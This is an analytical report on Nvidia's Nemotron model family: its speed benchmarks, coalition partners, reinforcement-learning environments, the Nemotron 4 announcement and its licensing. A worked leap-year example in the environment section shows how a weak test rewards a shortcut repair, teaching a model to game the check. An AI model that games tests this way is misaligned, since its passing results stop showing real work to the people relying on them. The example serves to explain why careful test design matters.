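NVIDIA reported that Super generated up to 2.2 times as many tokens per second as OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and up to 7.5 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. The tests ran on B200 chips with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, using the faster of two serving programs for each model. GPT-OSS ran with four-bit weights and Qwen with 16-bit weights, but NVIDIA does not state Super's format alongside these results. If Super ran in four bits, much of its lead over Qwen came from the number format. Outputs of 64,000 tokens also suit Super's Mamba-2 layers particularly well.

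Other comparisons suggest that 7.5 times is near the top of the range. Nano was 3.3 times as fast as a Qwen model of similar size when both ran in eight bits on an H200 chip. Ultra, on GB200 chips, was 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5-397B, with every model in NVFP4. That test was still slightly uneven, because Ultra ran on Nvidia's own serving software and the others ran on vLLM, an open-source program.

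Ultra fell behind Qwen when the input was 50,000 tokens and the output only 2,000. Arithmetic limits how fast a model reads input, and Ultra does about 3.2 times as much of it per token because it has 55 billion active parameters to Qwen's 17 billion. When a model writes for many users at once, the chips have to load nearly all the experts anyway, so total size matters more. Ultra is only 1.39 times as large as Qwen in total, and Mamba-2 more than makes up the difference. Ultra's slower reading is a weakness for agents that read long documents and give short answers. It matters less for agents that keep adding to the same conversation, since the server can reuse its stored work on the earlier text.

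*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the model as about as accurate as other open models, which is fair for some tasks but an overstatement for others. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Ultra scored 70.7% and the six other open models scored between 73.5% and 76.2%. It also came second to last on BrowseComp. But its score on the 2025 programming olympiad for school students would have placed it between the second and third human contestants. Nvidia also set aside two agent benchmarks and ran them only once, after training had finished. These scores are better evidence than most of the others because Nvidia couldn't have tuned the model to the tests. On one of them, PinchBench, Ultra scored 90.0, against 91.3 for the best model.

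Ultra was the least likely of the seven models to invent an answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but it also gave the second-fewest correct answers. Nvidia had trained it to abstain when unsure. This is probably a good tradeoff for a company that wants to build on the model and connect it to the company's own documents.

### What depends on Nvidia's hardware

Very little in the architecture requires an Nvidia chip. Mamba-2, attention and expert layers all come down to multiplication and addition, and a fixed-size summary uses less memory than a growing cache on any chip. LatentMoE relieves limits on memory and communication that every large AI system has. Nvidia also publishes 16-bit weights, which other makers' chips can handle. But each type of chip needs its own efficient software, and Nvidia has written that software for its own chips. All of the speeds above were measured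 on Nvidia chips, so they are a poor guide to how the models would compare with their rivals on chips from AMD or Google.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB200, can multiply numbers in the four-bit NVFP4 format directly. The older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can't, so the software stores Ultra's weights in four bits and expands them to 16 before each multiplication. On a machine with eight H100s, an eight-bit version of Ultra leaves about 10 gigabytes per chip for users' caches, while the four-bit version leaves about 40, so the machine can serve more users at once. Nvidia found that the four-bit version was also at least as fast as the eight-bit one over the range that mattered, even though Hopper chips can do eight-bit arithmetic. In principle, the same approach would save memory on another maker's chip, given suitable conversion software.

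Four-bit arithmetic is harder to carry over to other chips. Its peak speed on Nvidia's GB300 is three times that of eight-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia used it for most of Super's and Ultra's pretraining. A developer without such chips could still post-train the 16-bit weights but would need much more computing time to repeat the pretraining. On the same agent workload, Nemotron 3.5 Super produced 2.43 times as many tokens per second in NVFP4 as in 16 bits. This is the most useful measure of the format's overall value because it combines the benefits of smaller storage and faster arithmetic.

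The models also benefit from fast connections between chips. Nvidia's GB200 racks link 72 chips closely enough for tokens to move quickly between experts. During Ultra's post-training, the software at first split groups of experts across racks. Keeping each group in one rack raised throughput by 20%. Other makers also sell systems with fast links, but their customers would have to do this kind of tuning themselves.

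### Nemotron 3.5

Nvidia kept updating the family while the coalition worked on the next one. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient* (Briski, 2026) introduced a 30-billion-parameter successor to Nano on 11 August. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is the same size as Super but also handles images and video, followed on 15 October.

Nvidia made both by distillation. It started from the existing models and trained Super to match Ultra's predictions and Lightning to match Super's, using a trillion tokens for each. For Super, Nvidia also added text in Indian languages, more training on software projects and new post-training. The new Super scored 51.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, and beat Ultra, which has more than four times as many active parameters. Better training could evidently still improve a model of a given size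 a lot, and Nemotron 4 Super will have to improve on this version rather than the one from March.

The launch post, NVIDIA (2026), advertises up to five times the throughput of other open models of the same size. The fivefold lead is over a model called Inkling Small, in a chart comparing speeds on one cloud provider's service. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives lower figures that are more useful for planning a purchase. In an agent workload on a GB200, where the model had to produce at least 50 tokens per second for each user, its throughput was 2.34 times that of Qwen3.5 and 1.90 times that of the newer Qwen3.8 Flash-Next.

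Two smaller releases are meant for personal machines. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model for text and images. If its 74 billion parameters fit into the 24 gigabytes in its name, they average at most 2.6 bits each, well below NVFP4's 4.5. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes the other, a small model for quick conversation released in November. A separate drafting model proposes seven tokens for it in a single step, and Nvidia compresses the drafter to NVFP4 so it runs faster on chips with slower memory.

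## How the shared model is built and how far it has come

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 largely by itself, but it planned to divide the work on Nemotron 4. Nvidia and Mistral AI would pretrain a base model on DGX Cloud, the other coalition members would help with post-training, and the published model would become the foundation of the Nemotron 4 family. By 1 December 2026, Nvidia had announced Nemotron 4 Super, but there was no public sign of the shared model.

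In Catanzaro's account, reported by Turing Post, the coalition runs self-contained projects, each with its own partners, goals, licence and agreed contributions of data, computing and expertise. The first project is pretraining with Mistral AI. Later projects cover post-training and involve more partners, who can each steer the model towards their own uses.

### Pretraining with Mistral AI

In March, Nvidia gave no size, token count or completion date for the shared model. The pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model Nvidia has finished, is the best guide to the work Nvidia and Mistral AI have to do.

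Most of the decisions concern data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* sorts the training text into 19 categories. Filtered and synthetic web pages made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase and 38% in the second, when Nvidia favoured quality over variety. The rest included code, mathematics, academic papers, legal texts and Wikipedia. At the end Nvidia tried many ways of averaging copies of the model saved at different points, and chose one that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. A short extra phase then taught the model to handle long texts. Two companies that train one model together have to agree on many such choices, none of which has a single right answer.

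Small specialised datasets can raise test scores a lot even at this stage. In one experiment, Nvidia took a partly trained copy of Nemotron 3 Nano and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. Including a collection of legal datasets raised the average score on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, from 64.6 to 74.7. In a similar experiment, adding questions drawn from Wikipedia articles raised the score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 40.2 to 50.2. But Nvidia made some of the legal data by rewriting existing legal datasets as test-like questions, and one of the datasets has LegalBench in its name, so part of the LegalBench gain probably came from familiarity with the kind of question.

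This matters for Sarvam, which specializes in Indian languages. Ultra's pretraining covered eleven languages besides English, and Hindi was the only Indian one. A model learns most of what it knows of a language in pretraining, because post-training uses far less text. Sarvam could therefore probably help most by supplying text for pretraining, but the March plan puts every member except Mistral AI into post-training and "continued development". Nvidia did add text in Indian languages to Nemotron 3.5 Super. Sarvam could have supplied such text, but the addition doesn't prove that it did.

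Mistral AI and Nvidia have an older joint product that could be mistaken for the shared model because of its name. NVIDIA's *mistral-nemotron* describes this older model, which Mistral AI produced and Nvidia optimised for its chips.

### What the other members add

Once a base model exists, some members supply data, such as worked examples or agent traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent doing a job. Others supply evaluations, which measure what the model can do, or environments for training it. LangChain mainly contributes its agent harness, the software that presents tools to the model. A model trained with only one harness may make mistakes when another presents the same tools in a different format, so it helps to train with the software that customers will use.

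Nvidia tends to credit the coalition as a whole rather than individual members. It released Ultra in June "with contributions from the Nemotron Coalition", according to the company text reprinted in Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*, but the text doesn't list those contributions. According to the same text, the four companies that joined that day "will contribute" to the foundation of Nemotron 4. In December Nvidia again credited the coalition as a whole, this time with "data, expertise and domain intelligence" for Nemotron 4. The table compares each member's expected contribution with the public evidence that it has delivered.

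| Member | Expected part | Evidence of delivery by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Pretraining the shared model with Nvidia | Promise only; no published model |
| Cursor | Coding requirements and test data | Promise only |
| LangChain | Harness, and tests of agent skills | Its Deep Agents harness supports Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Sarvam | Indian languages and voice | Promise only |
| Black Forest Labs | Images and video | Promise only |
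| Perplexity | Model development expertise | Promise only, though it uses Ultra in its products |
| Reflection AI | Expertise in dependable open systems | Promise only |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Data collaboration | Promise only |
| Prime Intellect | Reinforcement-learning environments and software | Environments are public; their use in Nemotron 4 is undocumented |
| H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research | Data, environments, evaluations and expertise, promised jointly | Promise only |
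| ReversingLabs, Veracode | Cybersecurity data | Announced in December, without details |

A company labeled "promise only" may already have contributed, since members deliver training data privately and a developer normally documents it when the model comes out, if at all. Outsiders can't yet tell whether such a company is working on the model or has only agreed to be named as a member. Prime Intellect and LangChain are the exceptions because their contributions are public software, which anyone can inspect before Nemotron 4 comes out.

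Nvidia announced ReversingLabs and Veracode only months before the planned release. If they started only then, they were probably too late for pretraining, but new security tasks could still go into post-training.

### A reinforcement-learning environment step by step

An environment consists of a task, a place to work on it and a program that scores the result. Suppose the task is to fix a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function accepts every year divisible by 4, and a user has complained that it accepts 1900. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not.

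The environment gives the model the complaint and a copy of the code in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. The model reads the code, edits it and submits the new version. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts turn out differently. A hidden test then runs the versions from, say, eight attempts on four years. Each version gets a reward of 1 if all four answers are right and 0 otherwise.

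| Attempts | What the model changed | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 | 2100 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Added an exception for 1900 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 3 | Rejected every century year | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Rejected century years not divisible by 400 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 |

The training software compares each attempt with the average of the group, which is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

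advantage = reward − average reward

Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failed one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The software then adjusts the weights:

change in weights ∝ sum over all attempts of (advantage × gradient of the attempt's log-probability)

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Training moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to apply the full rule to a similar bug. This is the simplest version of a common method, and real training adds limits to keep any single update from changing the model too much.

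The quality of the result depends on the test. If this test had left out 2100, the three attempts that only made an exception for 1900 would also have earned a reward. The average reward would then be 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625, and each of the five rewarded attempts would have an advantage of +0.375. The model would learn the shortcut along with the proper repair, and the shortcut would be reinforced more because it came up more often. Writing tests that catch such shortcuts is slow and requires people who know how software fails in practice, so Cursor's knowledge of real programming could be valuable here.

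Cursor has promised evaluation data, though, which is meant for measuring a model, while an environment is meant for training it. The same bug and test can serve either purpose, but once a model has practised on a task, its score on that task no longer shows how well it handles new ones. Nvidia would have to keep some of Cursor's tests out of training if it wanted to use them to measure progress.

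Many useful tasks, such as writing a tactful reply to a customer, have no automatic test, so Nvidia trains another language model to judge the answers. The judge it published for Nemotron 3 Super is built on Alibaba's Qwen3, while the judge for Ultra is a version of Ultra itself. Such judges make more mistakes than a good software test, which is one reason developers rely so heavily on programming and mathematics for this kind of training.

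### Prime Intellect's environments and the hard part of training

Nvidia already runs this process on a large scale. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Nemotron 3 Super Tops The Open-Source AI Model Chart* reports that Super trained on 21 environment configurations and made more than 1.2 million attempts. Prime Intellect's hub has more than 2,500 environments, covering areas such as software engineering, web browsing, competition mathematics, cybersecurity and simulated robots. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since an environment may hold anywhere from one puzzle to thousands of tasks, but the hub still offers much more variety than Nvidia used for Super.

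Prime Intellect is also contributing tools for the environments, including verifiers, its software for writing tasks and scoring attempts, and Prime Sandbox, which runs the model's code in isolation. Both connect to NeMo Gym, Nvidia's system for running environments during training. The environments don't depend on a particular base model. The leap-year test, for example, works the same way whichever model wrote the code. Members therefore don't have to wait for Nvidia and Mistral AI to finish their work. They can prepare and test environments on Nemotron 3 now and reuse them for Nemotron 4.

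When it joined, Prime Intellect argued that "the hard part isn't pretraining anymore" but turning a capable base model into an agent that reliably gets work done. The company sells post-training services, so it has an interest in this being true, but some evidence supports the claim. Nemotron 3.5 Super beat the much larger Ultra on difficult programming tasks after better training. Nvidia also said in December that Microsoft, Salesforce and CrowdStrike had post-trained existing Nemotron models on their own data and reported accuracy gains of up to 60%, according to *輝達發表新一代AI模型Nemotron 4 推論吞吐量最高達5倍、明年初登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. That figure is a best case, and the companies measured the gains themselves on tasks they chose, but it still suggests that much of a model's ability on specific jobs comes from late training.

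Pretraining still limits what post-training can achieve, and the arithmetic of the example shows why. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)⁸

This is 90% for a base model that solves a task 25% of the time, but under 8% for one that solves it 1% of the time, so more than nine in ten of the weaker model's groups are wasted. A stronger base model therefore learns far more from the same 2,500 environments. Developers can reduce the problem with worked examples, easier versions of a task or partial rewards, but they can't eliminate it. Nvidia saw something similar with Ultra, which learned little from its teachers on the hardest exam questions because it rarely tried the right approach.

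Prime Intellect is probably right about where most of the remaining work lies for an ordinary company that adapts Nemotron, but less obviously right about Nvidia. Ultra's pretraining broke down twice, and Nvidia never found the cause of the second breakdown. Because Nvidia has to train something larger next time, it can't treat pretraining as a solved problem.

### From the March plan to the December announcement

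The public record of Nemotron 4 is short.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the news | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Nvidia | A base model with Mistral AI will underpin Nemotron 4; no size or date |
| 4 June | Nvidia | Four new members will contribute to the model |
| 11 August | The Information, carried by Reuters | Largest model to have at least 1 trillion parameters; final training unfinished |
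| 1 December | Nvidia | Nemotron 4 Super to come in early 2027, with a new architecture; Ultra and Lightning to follow |

In March, Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* repeated the plan for the shared model in almost the same words as the founding announcement. The first real detail came in August, when the technology news site The Information published a report citing several employees on the project. According to a Reuters summary carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), the employees expected the largest model to have at least a trillion parameters and thought it could be ready as early as late fall. Nvidia acknowledged working on Nemotron 4 but did not confirm the details.

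A trillion parameters would be nearly twice Ultra's 550 billion. Stored in the same mix of number formats as Ultra, at 5.03 bits each on average, they would take about 629 gigabytes. The trillion-parameter figure applies to the largest model, presumably Nemotron 4 Ultra. Little can be inferred from it about Nemotron 4 Super, which Nvidia plans to release first. The current Super has 120 billion parameters.

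The late-fall estimate was evidently optimistic, at least for a public release, though Nvidia had never set a deadline. It may have finished most of the training by December and be spending the remaining time on post-training and tests. But more than eight months after the coalition began, it had a release date for only one of the three models.

According to IT之家, Briski described Nemotron 4 in the December announcement as a multimodal family, one that handles inputs besides text, for agents that work on coding and office tasks over long periods. Super is for general agent work, Ultra for the most complex tasks and Lightning for cheap routine ones. Black Forest Labs' experience with images and video would suit a multimodal family, although Nvidia has already added both to Nemotron 3.5 Super on its own. 自由時報 adds that the new architecture is supposed to keep its speed as an agent's text gets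 longer, so that one chip can serve more users.

The Mamba-2 layers in Nemotron 3 also serve that purpose, and "new architecture" could mean anything from a modest revision of the same design to something quite different. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*, notes that Nvidia disclosed no parameter count, maximum text length or training data for Super, and published no detailed scores against rival models. In the meantime, developers will get Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model due in mid-December. It makes quick choices for agents, such as which tool to use or when to pass a problem to a larger model or a person.

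### Five times faster than what?

Nvidia's most specific claim about Nemotron 4 Super is that it will generate tokens up to five times as fast on coding, mathematics and multilingual benchmarks, with "frontier accuracy". Nvidia has not named a baseline, as 自由時報 points out. Hintze, in *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, assumed a comparison with similar models, while Faisal assumed one with the model's predecessors. Hintze's reading seems a little more likely, because Nvidia also promises "the highest efficiency in its class", which suggests a comparison with models of about the same size.

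The two readings have very different consequences. Nvidia's measurements of Nemotron 3.5 Super make it possible to estimate how much faster the new model would be than the one customers already have.

| If the baseline is | Nemotron 4 Super's speed relative to Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 5 times |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 5 ÷ 1.90 = about 2.6 times |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 ÷ 2.34 = about 2.1 times |
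| Inkling Small | About the same |

These figures are rough because the tests used different workloads and Nvidia's "up to" refers to the best case. But they range from a very large improvement to none. Inkling Small is in the table because it was the baseline for Nvidia's fivefold claim about Nemotron 3.5 Super.

Nvidia has advertised a fivefold speedup for four models in nine months, and the baseline has kept changing. Turing Post reported that the baseline for Nemotron 3 Super in March was the previous Nemotron model. For Ultra in June, Nvidia advertised "up to 5x faster inference", and the technical report listed speeds 1.6 to 5.9 times those of three named rivals, which anyone could check. The December claim can't be checked as easily until Nvidia publishes the same information, so for now it is a poor basis for planning how many chips to buy.

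The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Nemotron 3 Super uses multi-token prediction, so its speed depends partly on the kind of text. Its drafts worked best on multilingual text, which is one of the three categories in the new claim. If Nemotron 4 drafts in the same way, its speed in open-ended conversation could well be lower.

### Whether the shared model exists

There is no public evidence that Nvidia and Mistral AI have finished the base model they announced in March, or that Nemotron 4 Super is built on it. The reports by IT之家, 自由時報, Hintze and Faisal on the December announcement don't mention the base model. But IT之家 and Hintze name Mistral AI among the partners developing Nemotron 4, so the company evidently hasn't left the coalition.

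Nvidia's wording has become vaguer over time. In March it described the shared model as a joint project of two named companies and said the model would "underpin" the family. In June it still called an open model trained on DGX Cloud the foundation of Nemotron 4, but attributed that model to the coalition. By December it said that Nemotron 4 was built with the coalition's data and expertise and powered by a new architecture. The simplest reading is that the project went ahead and Nvidia stopped explaining it in every press release. Turing Post had already written in the spring that the model pretrained with Mistral AI had become the Nemotron 4 base. But the December wording would be equally accurate if Nvidia had pretrained Super alone and used the members' data only afterwards.

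It is also unclear what "underpin" means technically, because a base model has one size and Nemotron 4 will come in three. Nvidia could pretrain each size separately, in which case the shared model might be the base of only one. Or it could pretrain the largest and train the smaller ones to match its predictions, as it did when it used Ultra to help make Nemotron 3.5 Super. The shared model would then have influenced the whole family, but most users would never run it. If Nvidia planned to do this with the trillion-parameter model, it would need that model well before Super's release, even though it would release Super first.

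A model card, the documentation normally published with a model's weights, could settle the matter by naming the base model and who trained it. Nvidia published Ultra's base model as well as the finished one. If it does the same with Nemotron 4, outsiders will at least be able to examine the base model Mistral AI helped make.

### Nemotron among the open-weight models

Nemotron 4 will have to improve greatly on Nemotron 3 Super to match the leading closed models. TechBriefly's *new nvidia ai model reaches record 478 tokens per second* (2026) reported that Super scored 36 at its release in March on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33, while the leading closed models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 57. Super was the fastest model in its class, though, producing 478 tokens per second, compared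 with 264 for the next fastest, gpt-oss-120B.

Size explains some of the gap in ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the leading open-weight models of the time were three to eight times as large as Super. Kimi K2.5 had a trillion parameters and GLM-5 had 744 billion. Super scored only 29% on a hard set of command-line tasks for agents, although that was a clear improvement on Nano. Ultra narrowed the difference in size. When it came out in June, it was the highest-scoring American open-weight model on the index, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, but several Chinese models still ranked above it.

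Nemotron 3 Super soon fell further behind the top models. A September listing on FlowHunt, a site that compares models, gives it an index score of 12.8 and ranks it 37th of 45 models. Mistral Large 4 scored 38.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 56.0. Super's weights hadn't changed since March, so its fall from 36 to 12.8 most likely means that Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but Super went from 63% of the top closed models' score in March to 23% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's in September.

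The March model isn't a fair measure of the whole family, since Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super are both better. The listing is still informative about Mistral AI, whose own model scored three times as high as Nvidia's on the same test. If the pretraining project combines Nvidia's skill at making models fast with what Mistral AI evidently knows about making them capable, Nemotron 4 could improve by more than Nvidia would manage alone.

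By December the best open-weight models had come fairly close to the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate how many months behind they were. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Faisal notes that Amazon unveiled Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December, the same day Nvidia announced Nemotron 4. So Nvidia no longer has the best American open-weight model, and on this measure every Nemotron model released so far must be at least six months behind.

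This makes it hard to call Nemotron "frontier", if the word means at or near the best general ability available. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a reasonable claim to the term, and Ergo is borderline. Nvidia's models have led many tests of speed for a given level of accuracy, so it can fairly call them frontier in that sense. It can also point to individual successes, such as Super topping the "chart" in Wccftech's headline, but that chart is a single benchmark of 1,150 office tasks, and Nvidia supplied the results.

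Nemotron 4 could change this, but the best closed models keep improving. If Nemotron 4 Super comes out in February 2027, it will have to match the best closed models of November 2026 to be no further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro was in December. That will be hard for what is likely to be a mid-sized model designed for efficiency. Nemotron 4 Ultra probably has a better chance of reaching the frontier, but Nvidia has not given a release date for it.

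## What is released and under what terms

Nvidia has not yet published any part of Nemotron 4, so the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 releases are the best guide to what its release will include. A complete release includes the weights, a licence, the training data, the training code, the recipes (the settings and the order of the steps) and the evaluations behind the published scores.

### The parts of a release

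The totals in this table come from NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview of the family from August 2026.

| Part | Status | What Nvidia publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | 16-bit versions, and smaller versions of most models |
| Pretraining data | Partly public | More than 10 trillion tokens, some of them only on application |
| Post-training data | Partly public | About 50 million examples |
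| Reinforcement-learning environments | Partly public | 55 environments and about 2 million tasks |
| Training code | Public | Nvidia's general training software, plus code for Nemotron |
| Recipes | Public | Technical reports and training settings |
| Evaluations | Public for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Prompts, settings and scoring rules |

Nvidia has kept the main promises made in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, including its target of over 10 trillion tokens of data. Outsiders can use the evaluation recipes to rerun Nvidia's tests, although Nvidia warns that this does not make its scores independent measurements.

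The data is the least open part of the release. In its documentation for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA (2026) lists six groups of pretraining datasets that add up to about 12 trillion tokens, while the model trained on more than 20 trillion. Developers often train on good text more than once, so the difference doesn't show how much Nvidia withheld. Anyone can download a sample of the code, mathematics and multilingual data, but Nvidia has to approve each request for the rest.

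The same documentation names 15 private datasets. Six come from other parties and include programming problems from HackerRank, software tasks from Mercor and search data made with Gemini 3 and GPT-5. The other nine are Nvidia's own and include material for competitive programming, repairing software and working with long texts. Most of the 15 seem to be for post-training, so another laboratory could get quite close to Lightning's pretraining with the public material but would have more trouble reproducing its agent skills.

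Even incomplete data helps people check a model. Nvidia found that some of the teacher models it used produced answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed these examples with keyword filters, which are fairly crude. Researchers can search the published post-training data for examples the filters missed, which they could not do if Nvidia had released only the weights.

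### From Nvidia's own licences to OpenMDW

Nvidia's terms have become much looser since 2023. In a licence from November of that year, NVIDIA (2023) forbade customers to use its "AI Foundation Models" in any way that would make the models subject to an open-source licence. Ultra and the Nemotron 3.5 models now use OpenMDW-1.1 (Open Model, Data and Weights), a licence from the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the foundation developed the licence with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others.

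Software licences fit AI models badly because a release mixes code with weights, data and documents. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, recommends data licences for weights and datasets, and Creative Commons licences for documentation. The OpenMDW licence can cover all of these in one short text. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May and announced that Nvidia would use it for future Nemotron models.

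The licence is free and lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the material. People who pass it on must include the licence and any copyright notices. The licence places no restrictions on a model's output, so a company can use text from Ultra to train a competing model. Users lose these rights if they break the terms, or if they sue someone claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first.

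The table compares OpenMDW-1.1, as reproduced in *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), with two earlier NVIDIA licences. These are the general licence for open models, which NVIDIA last revised in October 2025, and the licence it wrote for Nemotron that December.

| | Nvidia Open Model License | Nemotron licence | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models | None of the main ones | Nano and Super | Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 |
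| Described as irrevocable | No | Yes | No, but no general right to revoke |
| Removing safety guardrails | Ends the licence unless the user adds similar ones | No rule | No rule |
| Changes to the terms | Nvidia may update them to comply with the law | No such right | No such right |
| Lawsuits that end the licence | Claims that the model infringes | Claims about the model or its output | Claims about the released material |
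| Must the user cover Nvidia's costs if a third party sues over the user's use? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the rule on lawsuits, a newspaper that used Nemotron and sued because the model's output reproduced its articles would lose the right to use Nemotron 3 Super. It would probably keep its rights to Ultra, unless it also claimed that the weights or the published data infringed its copyright. Nvidia did not move Nano and Super to the new licence when it adopted OpenMDW, so a company that uses both Super and Ultra has to follow two sets of rules.

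A single release can also include components under different licences. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, gives the example of Nemotron Parse 2.0, a model that reads documents. Nvidia licensed the model under OpenMDW-1.1 but its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, under a Creative Commons licence.

Nvidia is the biggest user of OpenMDW. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, on the licence's own website, Cross (2026) counted 48 groups of models under the licence in August, 30 of them Nvidia's. Nvidia also influenced the licence's text. According to the Linux Foundation, quoted in *For Approval*, Nvidia's Open Model License inspired the main change in version 1.1, which extended the licence's rule on lawsuits to cover copyright as well as patents.

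### The dispute over the licence

On 13 August 2026 Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, to approve OpenMDW-1.1. Several people objected on the initiative's mailing list.

The lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, criticised a clause that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material. It is unsettled whether training on copyrighted text is lawful, so a user might need permission from everyone whose writing is in the training data, which would be impossible to get. Chestek worries that a developer sued over a customer's use could declare that the customer had broken this duty and end the licence. The customer might then lose its whole business.

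In *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation answered that the clause only allocates risk and that it could explain this in its published guidance. Most lawyers would probably read the clause this way, since it sits among the usual disclaimers. But guidance is weaker protection than the licence itself, and the foundation acknowledged that a later correction would not apply to models already shipped with the old text.

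Richard Fontana, writing from a Red Hat address, objected to the breadth of the lawsuit rule, under which a claim about one item in a release ends the user's rights to all the others. An author who found a pirated book in a Nemotron dataset and sued over it could also lose the right to run the model, even if the claim did not concern the weights. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, replied that the initiative had once approved a licence from the library organisation OCLC that contained a comparable rule.

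The problem Chestek raises could affect any company that runs Nemotron, even one that never sues anyone. The problem Fontana raises matters most to publishers and authors, because Nvidia publishes a large amount of text from the web.

### Whether Nemotron is open source

The Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) links to the group's definition of open-source AI, which is based on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. The 2024 definition requires developers to release the weights on approved terms, publish the code for training and running the model, and describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Developers don't have to publish data they cannot legally share, but they must describe it and list where people can get the rest.

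Nemotron 3.5 Lightning does well on weights and code but falls somewhat short on data. Its documentation gives little more than a name for several private datasets and lists the models behind many of them as "undisclosed" or "unknown". The weights also need an approved licence, and OpenMDW-1.1 was still under review in August. Approval would settle the licence question but wouldn't fill the gaps in the data description.

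Few other developers do better. TechTarget reports on a May 2026 survey of 68 models by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. Of the 40 that were not closed, none qualified as open-source AI, and O'Grady classed half as "open weights" and half as "weights available". The survey came before Ultra and Nemotron 3.5, but it suggests that the definition is very hard for current models to meet. "Open-weight" is the safest description of Nemotron, although it leaves out the trillions of tokens of training data that come with the family.

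### What the coalition has promised

In March Nvidia promised that the base model it develops with Mistral AI would be "open sourced". It didn't name a licence or say whether it would also release the data and code. Nvidia will probably choose OpenMDW-1.1, because it plans to use that licence for future Nemotron models. But Catanzaro has described the coalition's projects as having their own licences, and Mistral AI may want to influence the choice.

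Nvidia has promised even less about the material that members contribute. In August it credited the coalition with evaluation methods, inference software and datasets for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, but it didn't name the members or state the terms, so outsiders can't tell which of the published datasets, if any, came from the coalition. Keeping evaluations such as Cursor's programming tests private is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train on them. That reason doesn't apply to training data, and a member that contributes data for an open model has no public assurance that others will be able to use it.

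Only Prime Intellect has named the licences it will use, Apache-2.0 and CC-BY-4.0. Apache-2.0 is a common software licence that also grants patent rights, and CC-BY-4.0 allows any use of data or text as long as the user credits the source. Customers can combine its public environments with their own data on their own machines, without publishing anything confidential. Nvidia could have asked every member for a similar commitment, at least for training material.

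### Jupiter-N

In October Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, promoted Nvidia's models to European organisations as something they could adapt with local data and run on infrastructure they control. George Drayson of Locai Labs and University College London had already done this in April with Jupiter-N, a version of Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh speakers and British institutions. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, lists the full training mixture:

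| Dataset | Origin | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a computer terminal | Nvidia's published data | 30,000 | 595.9 million |
| Chats that follow instructions | Nvidia's published data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| Welsh chats | Nvidia's data, translated by a Qwen model | 20,000 | 35.9 million |
| General chats | Written by Nemotron 3 Super | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
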